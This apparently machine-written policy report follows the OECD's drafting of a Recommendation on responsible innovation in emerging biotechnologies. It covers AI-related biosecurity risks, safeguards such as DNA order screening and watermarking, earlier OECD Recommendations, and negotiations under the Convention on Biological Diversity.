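Experts disagree mainly about how much these abilities add to what a determined person could already do. The less worried point out that hands-on skill, equipment and materials are still hard to obtain, and the Active Site trial supports them. The more worried expect better models and automated laboratories to weaken that barrier. The second view deserves more weight in policy because safeguards take years to set up, while models improve within months. NTI shares this view, and its AIxBio Global Forum has published a statement urging governments, industry, scientists and funders to protect biology against misuse. AlBlooshi, Al Khzaimi and Ahmad (2025) also argue that oversight is lagging behind the technology, and want poorer countries to have equal access to both the tools and the safeguards.

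### Safeguards for AI design tools

Companies that run chatbots can make them refuse dangerous requests and use separate software to monitor conversations. Anthropic introduced stricter protections of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone seeking a biological weapon, though it had not concluded that the model was dangerous. These protections work only while the company controls access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run a copy without the monitoring.

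Developers of open biological models have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the data for Evo 2, its DNA model. This made the model much worse at tasks involving those viruses but did little damage to its other uses. A skilled user could reverse the precaution by training an open model further on the missing data.

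Watermarks could help trace a protein to the model, or even the user, that produced it. In *FoldMark* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained protein design models to hide a code in the structures they generate, with little effect on the quality of the designs. Matching software can recover the code. This might help investigators after an incident, or reassure a DNA seller that an order came from a tool with good safeguards. But a watermark only identifies a protein's source and doesn't show whether the protein is safe. A malicious designer would choose a tool that adds no watermark, so a missing one means very little unless nearly all developers use them.

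The last check comes when DNA is sold, since a design on a computer can do no physical harm until someone makes it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI can weaken this check. Working only on computers, the team used AI to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and some screening systems missed many of them. The team told the systems' suppliers before publishing, and most improved their software. The updated systems caught on average 97% of the versions most likely to still work.

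The team also put its most sensitive data under controlled access. Researchers must apply to an independent biosecurity organisation, which checks who they are and why they want the data. This is a practical answer to the OECD's question about openness and security, since it restricts the sensitive details but still lets anyone read the finding.

Screening DNA orders probably offers the most protection of these measures, because it applies no matter which model produced the design. Safeguards inside AI tools are still worth having, especially inexpensive ones, but they depend on every important developer taking part.

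### What has changed since the assessment

The OECD's outlook chapter, published in the same year as the policy paper, says that convergence between biotechnology and AI "is just gearing up", a description that is now out of date. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed more than 36,000 variations of a chemical mixture for making proteins outside living cells. Robots tested them, though people still prepared materials, loaded the machines and supervised. The model used the results to plan the next round, and the best mixture cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%.

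The Wisconsin system was built for one narrow task, whereas GPT-5 is a general model that millions of people have used for other things. By June 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Generative biology is here. Is the workforce ready?* described autonomous laboratories as already emerging. The OECD's questions about oversight have therefore become more urgent, and its estimate of a three- to sixfold gain in speed, based on one project in 2024, is now mostly of historical interest.

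The policy paper allowed for some of this. Its abstract calls for further analysis where uncertainty is high, including continued monitoring of the technology, and for more use of international forums. Monitoring would be most useful if the OECD agreed in advance how to respond to the findings, for instance which new capabilities should trigger a review of the rules. Otherwise governments may receive accurate reports of changes but not be prepared to act on them.

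The OECD presented the assessment in a webinar on 27 May 2026, almost six months after publication. Its secretariat summarised the findings, and guests from universities, technology companies and governments gave short talks on developments in their fields, then joined a discussion with the audience. The OECD asked where the convergence was heading, how policymakers could steer it and where the OECD should focus its own work. The event notice does not list the speakers or include answers to those questions.

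## From the group's advice to a draft OECD Recommendation

The focus group's working paper and the OECD's later assessment of AI gave governments advice they could ignore. An OECD Recommendation involves a stronger commitment from governments, because their own representatives agree to the text. BNCT, the OECD's working party on biotechnology, is drafting a Recommendation on responsible innovation. As of early December 2026, the OECD had not announced its adoption.

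### What a Recommendation asks of governments

The OECD can adopt Decisions, which legally bind its members, and Recommendations, which do not. The OECD explains in a note published with its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Safety Considerations for Applications of Recombinant DNA* (1986) that practice gives Recommendations "great moral force" as an expression of political will. It expects countries that adhere to a Recommendation to do their utmost to carry it out in full. A member that doesn't intend to do so usually abstains, although no rule requires this.

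If the new Recommendation asked governments to make DNA sellers check their orders, a seller in an adhering country would have no new duty until its own government passed a rule. Other members could complain if the government did nothing, but they could not fine it. The text would probably be most useful to officials who already wanted such a rule and needed an argument to give their ministers.

BNCT's government delegates work on the text first. Their parent committee, the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy, then proposes it to the OECD Council, where every member has a seat. The OECD describes much the same process for another Recommendation, which two other working parties were revising in 2023. According to the OECD, the Council adopted 15 new or updated legal instruments between May 2024 and June 2025, so adoption is fairly routine, although agreeing on the wording can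 take years.

### Two precedents

The Council adopted the 1986 Recommendation when recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different sources, was moving from research laboratories into industry. The Council recommended that factories use organisms of intrinsically low risk wherever possible, with extra containment if a risk assessment called for it. It also recommended an independent review of each proposed use on farms or in the open environment, with testing moving gradually from the laboratory to a growth chamber, a greenhouse, a small field trial and finally a large one.

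This guidance is practical, since a regulator can tell whether a company has skipped the greenhouse stage. But the Council also saw "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on such organisms, and asked governments to avoid undue burdens on the technology. Its safety measures concern accidents and don't address people who make dangerous organisms on purpose.

The second precedent came from BNCT's own work on neurotechnology, which covers devices and procedures that monitor or alter the brain and nervous system. BNCT held workshops on the subject from 2015 to 2019. A steering group of delegates and appointed experts oversaw them and helped to write the principles. The OECD Council adopted the resulting *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) on 11 December 2019.

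It contains nine principles for companies and researchers as well as governments. One promotes "cultures of stewardship and trust", which closely resembles the culture of responsibility that the focus group later favoured. The last, on misuse, calls for ways to anticipate harmful uses before anyone deploys a technology, and for action against the manipulation of people's decisions, for instance through intrusive surveillance. It also asks everyone involved to "take active steps to protect against potential misuse", but only "where possible", and it does not specify the steps. If a recommendation on biotechnology were worded this generally, a government could claim to comply without requiring anyone to screen DNA orders.

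The follow-up arrangements are firmer. The Council instructed the committee, working through BNCT, to monitor implementation and report back within five years, then at least every ten years. A ten-year gap between reports would be far too long for synthetic biology combined with AI.

### The drafting, from February to December 2025

In its February 2025 article on the focus group's findings, the OECD called a "Recommendation on Responsible Innovation in Synthetic Biology" an important next step. The Recommendation's stated aim was to help people across the field innovate while mitigating risks and respecting shared values. The article did not link the Recommendation specifically to AI or misuse.

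Both subjects came up soon afterwards. On 27 February the OECD and the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, held a one-day workshop there for 50 scholars, government representatives and industry leaders. It followed a summit marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA. According to the Hoover Institution, the workshop covered:

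- pathogen research and biological weapons
- artificial intelligence
- synthetic cells
- biotechnology "beyond containment"
- broader ways of thinking about biotechnology's place in society

No other drafting meeting has a public agenda that deals so explicitly with security. The Hoover Institution's account says the discussions would inform the OECD's recommendations, but it doesn't report what participants concluded about weapons or AI. It quotes Drew Endy, who had co-organised the Asilomar summit, on the need to help leaders "do the best they can". David Winickoff of the OECD said the partners would "build the bridge from expertise to policy".

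The OECD later cited the workshop's report in its May 2026 policy paper to argue that governance has to deal with less visible, systemic risks as well as isolated catastrophes. That is reasonable, because some effects of engineered organisms may build up slowly and across borders. But slow ecological change and a deliberate attack need different safeguards, and a text that treats them together could easily be vague about both.

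By September the OECD had a draft to discuss and had planned an expert meeting in South Korea for the 26th. The day before the meeting, a Korean newspaper interviewed Winickoff, the secretary of BNCT and co-leader of GFTech, about the plans at a biotechnology conference in Incheon. The English version of the interview, Asia Economy's *OECD to Include Biosecurity and Data Access in Recommendations* (2025), misspells his surname as "Wijnkoop".

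Winickoff said the Recommendation would address biosecurity, including principles against turning biological materials into weapons. It would also cover cross-border access to data, particularly data produced by combining synthetic biology with AI, as well as biofoundries and the exchange of their technology between countries. He also mentioned public goals such as ending hunger and disease.

A principle against weapons would add little by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already prohibits countries from developing or producing biological weapons. It is harder to specify what laboratories, DNA sellers and software developers should do to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would ignore such a ban.

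This account presents AI as a question of sharing data rather than as a design tool that someone might misuse. But a model trained on shared data about dangerous viruses could become better at designing them, so any call for data to flow across borders should exclude that small category. Exchanging biofoundry technology could let scientists in poorer countries do work they now have to send abroad, but every new facility needs someone to check what its customers want built.

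Winickoff also said that the OECD's role was to define risks clearly and "regulate only the necessary aspects". The OECD cannot regulate laboratories, so he presumably meant that its members should keep their rules narrow. He praised Korea for making regulation predictable with its new Synthetic Biology Promotion Act. Asia Economy does not list the experts due to meet the next day.

The last of the 2025 meetings took place in Paris on 9 December, five days after the OECD published its assessment of AI and automation. The OECD and the United Kingdom brought together people from industry, universities, civil society and government to review draft recommendations. iGEM's delegation included former entrants to its student competition who now work in research, policy and start-ups.

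One of them, Clemens Boehm, thought early-career researchers' laboratory experience made risks and constraints more concrete. Another, Marina Maletic, said iGEM taught her to consider biosafety and later effects as well as technical feasibility. Nadine Bongaerts said governance would need cooperation across sectors and countries, partly to give different disciplines a shared language. Participants generally wanted rules strong enough to protect people and ecosystems but flexible enough to let research continue.

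Few people would disagree with that, which limits its value as guidance. iGEM's account does not mention AI or describe any discussion of deliberate misuse, but it was written to show the value of iGEM's involvement, so the working sessions may well have covered both. Several participants recognised that turning shared principles into concrete practices would be the difficult part.

### A later date and a broader title

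In September 2025 the OECD's target date for the Recommendation was April 2026. The May 2026 policy paper by Sarliève and García gives the end of 2026 instead and uses a new title, "Responsible Innovation in Emerging Biotechnologies", without explaining either change. The Paris workshop already had "emerging biotechnologies" in its name, but the Korean interview still referred to synthetic biology.

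The new title could affect what the Recommendation covers. People have argued for years about where synthetic biology ends and ordinary genetic engineering begins, and a broader term makes that argument less important. It also means a single text has to cover more techniques, which could lead the drafters to use general language. For biosecurity, a list of specific activities, such as selling synthetic DNA or running a biofoundry for outside customers, would matter more than the name of the field.

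### What the May 2026 paper found

Sarliève and García wrote the paper as "a key analytical contribution" to the Recommendation. They had British funding, and Winickoff and a colleague oversaw the work. The OECD (2026) published the paper on 21 May. It uses the five elements of the OECD's Framework for Anticipatory Governance to compare governments' approaches to synthetic biology, including national strategies, funding, regulation, public consultation and expert advisory bodies.

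Its main finding is that governments already have many relevant policies, but rarely design them to work together. The OECD supports this with a 2025 article by Hynek on security threats from the convergence of synthetic biology and AI. In biosecurity, for example, a science ministry may pay for a biofoundry while a health ministry writes guidance on dangerous pathogens, and neither may be responsible for checking the biofoundry's customers.

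Many national strategies name sustainability, safety, equity and public benefit as principles. According to the OECD, governments put these into practice through ethics bodies, research on social effects, codes of conduct and conditions on funding. One such ethics body, the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, published a report on synthetic biology in 2010. But many countries have not fully built the principles in their strategies into policy instruments. Funding conditions are among the more effective ways to do this, because a laboratory that ignores them can lose funding. The American DNA screening policy of November 2026 uses such conditions.

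**Strategic intelligence.** Governments are doing more foresight, horizon scanning and technology assessment. France's parliamentary office for technology assessment reported on synthetic biology as early as 2012, in another study the paper cites. The OECD finds that such work can reduce uncertainty for regulators and companies when governments build it into regular policy cycles. However, the capacity to do it remains fragmented. Regular updates matter more than the quality of any single study, because an official can learn the basic issues from a 2012 report but can't use it to judge an AI model released last month.

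Researchers, companies, civil society groups and the public now have more formal ways to influence policy, including consultations, advisory panels and permanent platforms, but the paper describes much of this engagement as "episodic". The OECD's own drafting has a similar weakness, since the Stanford and Paris workshops lasted a day each. The focus group met repeatedly over about a year, which was closer to what the OECD recommends to governments.

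**Agile regulation.** Some countries are trying pilot projects, guidance that regulators revise as they learn, and regulatory sandboxes. These usually supplement existing rules. A sandbox suits a company with an unusual soil microbe, but does little against misuse because someone planning harm won't apply to join. Guidance that regulators revise often is more useful for security, particularly for updating lists of dangerous DNA sequences.

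The paper also finds that regulators struggle with products that cross sector boundaries, which leave gaps in regulation in some places and overlaps in others. The United States divides the regulation of biotechnology products among three federal agencies. In a 2015 memorandum cited in the paper, the White House told them to clarify their roles.

Countries cooperate on synthetic biology through research partnerships, technical standards and talks between governments. The OECD hopes this will reduce differences between national rules and strengthen biosecurity worldwide, but competition may hinder it. The European Union's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, Britain's Science and Technology Framework and the American list of critical and emerging technologies all include synthetic biology, and the OECD itself links the field to national security and geopolitical competition. Governments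 that see synthetic biology as a strategic asset may still agree on safety rules, but they will probably be less willing to share data and equipment.

The paper's advice follows the same five headings. Its executive summary urges governments to keep "robust biosafety and biosecurity safeguards" while making regulation more adaptive, but does not specify which safeguards. The paper notes that AI speeds up discovery and cites the sudden rise of generative AI as an example of technology outpacing policy. Both points support acting early, but neither is guidance on what a government should require of a company that releases a protein design model.

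### The Convention on Biological Diversity

Most of the world's governments also discuss synthetic biology under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty in force since 1993. It has 196 Parties, while the OECD has 38 members. The Parties include China and India, which are not in the OECD. The United States is an OECD member but has never ratified the Convention. The Convention aims to conserve biodiversity, use it sustainably and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly, so its Parties pay most attention to engineered organisms in the environment and to poorer countries' access to technology.

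They have also been more cautious than the OECD. *Keeping pace with synthetic biology* (2026), an article from the European Biosafety Association (EBSA), says that in 2010 they urged caution about releasing synthetic life, cells or genomes into the environment. In 2014 they called for a precautionary approach, which broadly means not delaying protective measures just because full scientific certainty is lacking. They reaffirmed this approach in a later decision.

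Many delegations at the 2014 talks had instructions to seek a complete moratorium on releases, according to the Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the biotechnology industry. Brazil and four OECD members (Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom) led the opposition.

AI has become a prominent concern under the Convention too. In February and March 2026, 347 people from 64 countries took part in an online forum on synthetic biology. According to EBSA, contributors considered the field's merging with AI and automation the most striking recent development. They expected AI-driven biofoundries to help with sustainable farming and pollution control, but worried that the same tools could speed up the development of harmful organisms and make them harder to detect. The OECD's public accounts of its drafting meetings contain no statement of the danger as clear as this.

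The Parties have found it hard to agree on a response. An expert group set up in 2024 put AI and computational biology among five priority topics. At a meeting in Nairobi in July 2026, governments argued over whether a new group should develop a method for assessing such topics and then apply it. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, describe the dispute for the Third World Network and clearly favour stricter assessment. They report that the European Union, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland, South Africa and others supported a new group. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe spoke against one, and written statements from Australia and New Zealand proposed ending the process. When the meeting ended, the draft decision still had many brackets, which mark disputed wording.

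OECD members were thus on both sides. The disagreement was about a UN expert group rather than the OECD's draft, but it suggests that even governments with similar interests differ over how much scrutiny the field needs. BNCT can probably agree on a text more easily, because it has fewer governments to satisfy and they are not negotiating a binding treaty. However, the text will have less influence outside the OECD, where some of the weak points in biosecurity are.

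The Convention's Parties considered the bracketed text at their October 2026 conference in Yerevan, Armenia, and adopted nearly 50 decisions there. The OECD (2026) also took part in the conference. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), a press release issued at the close, lists synthetic biology among the subjects of negotiated decisions but does not indicate whether the Parties agreed to the new expert group.
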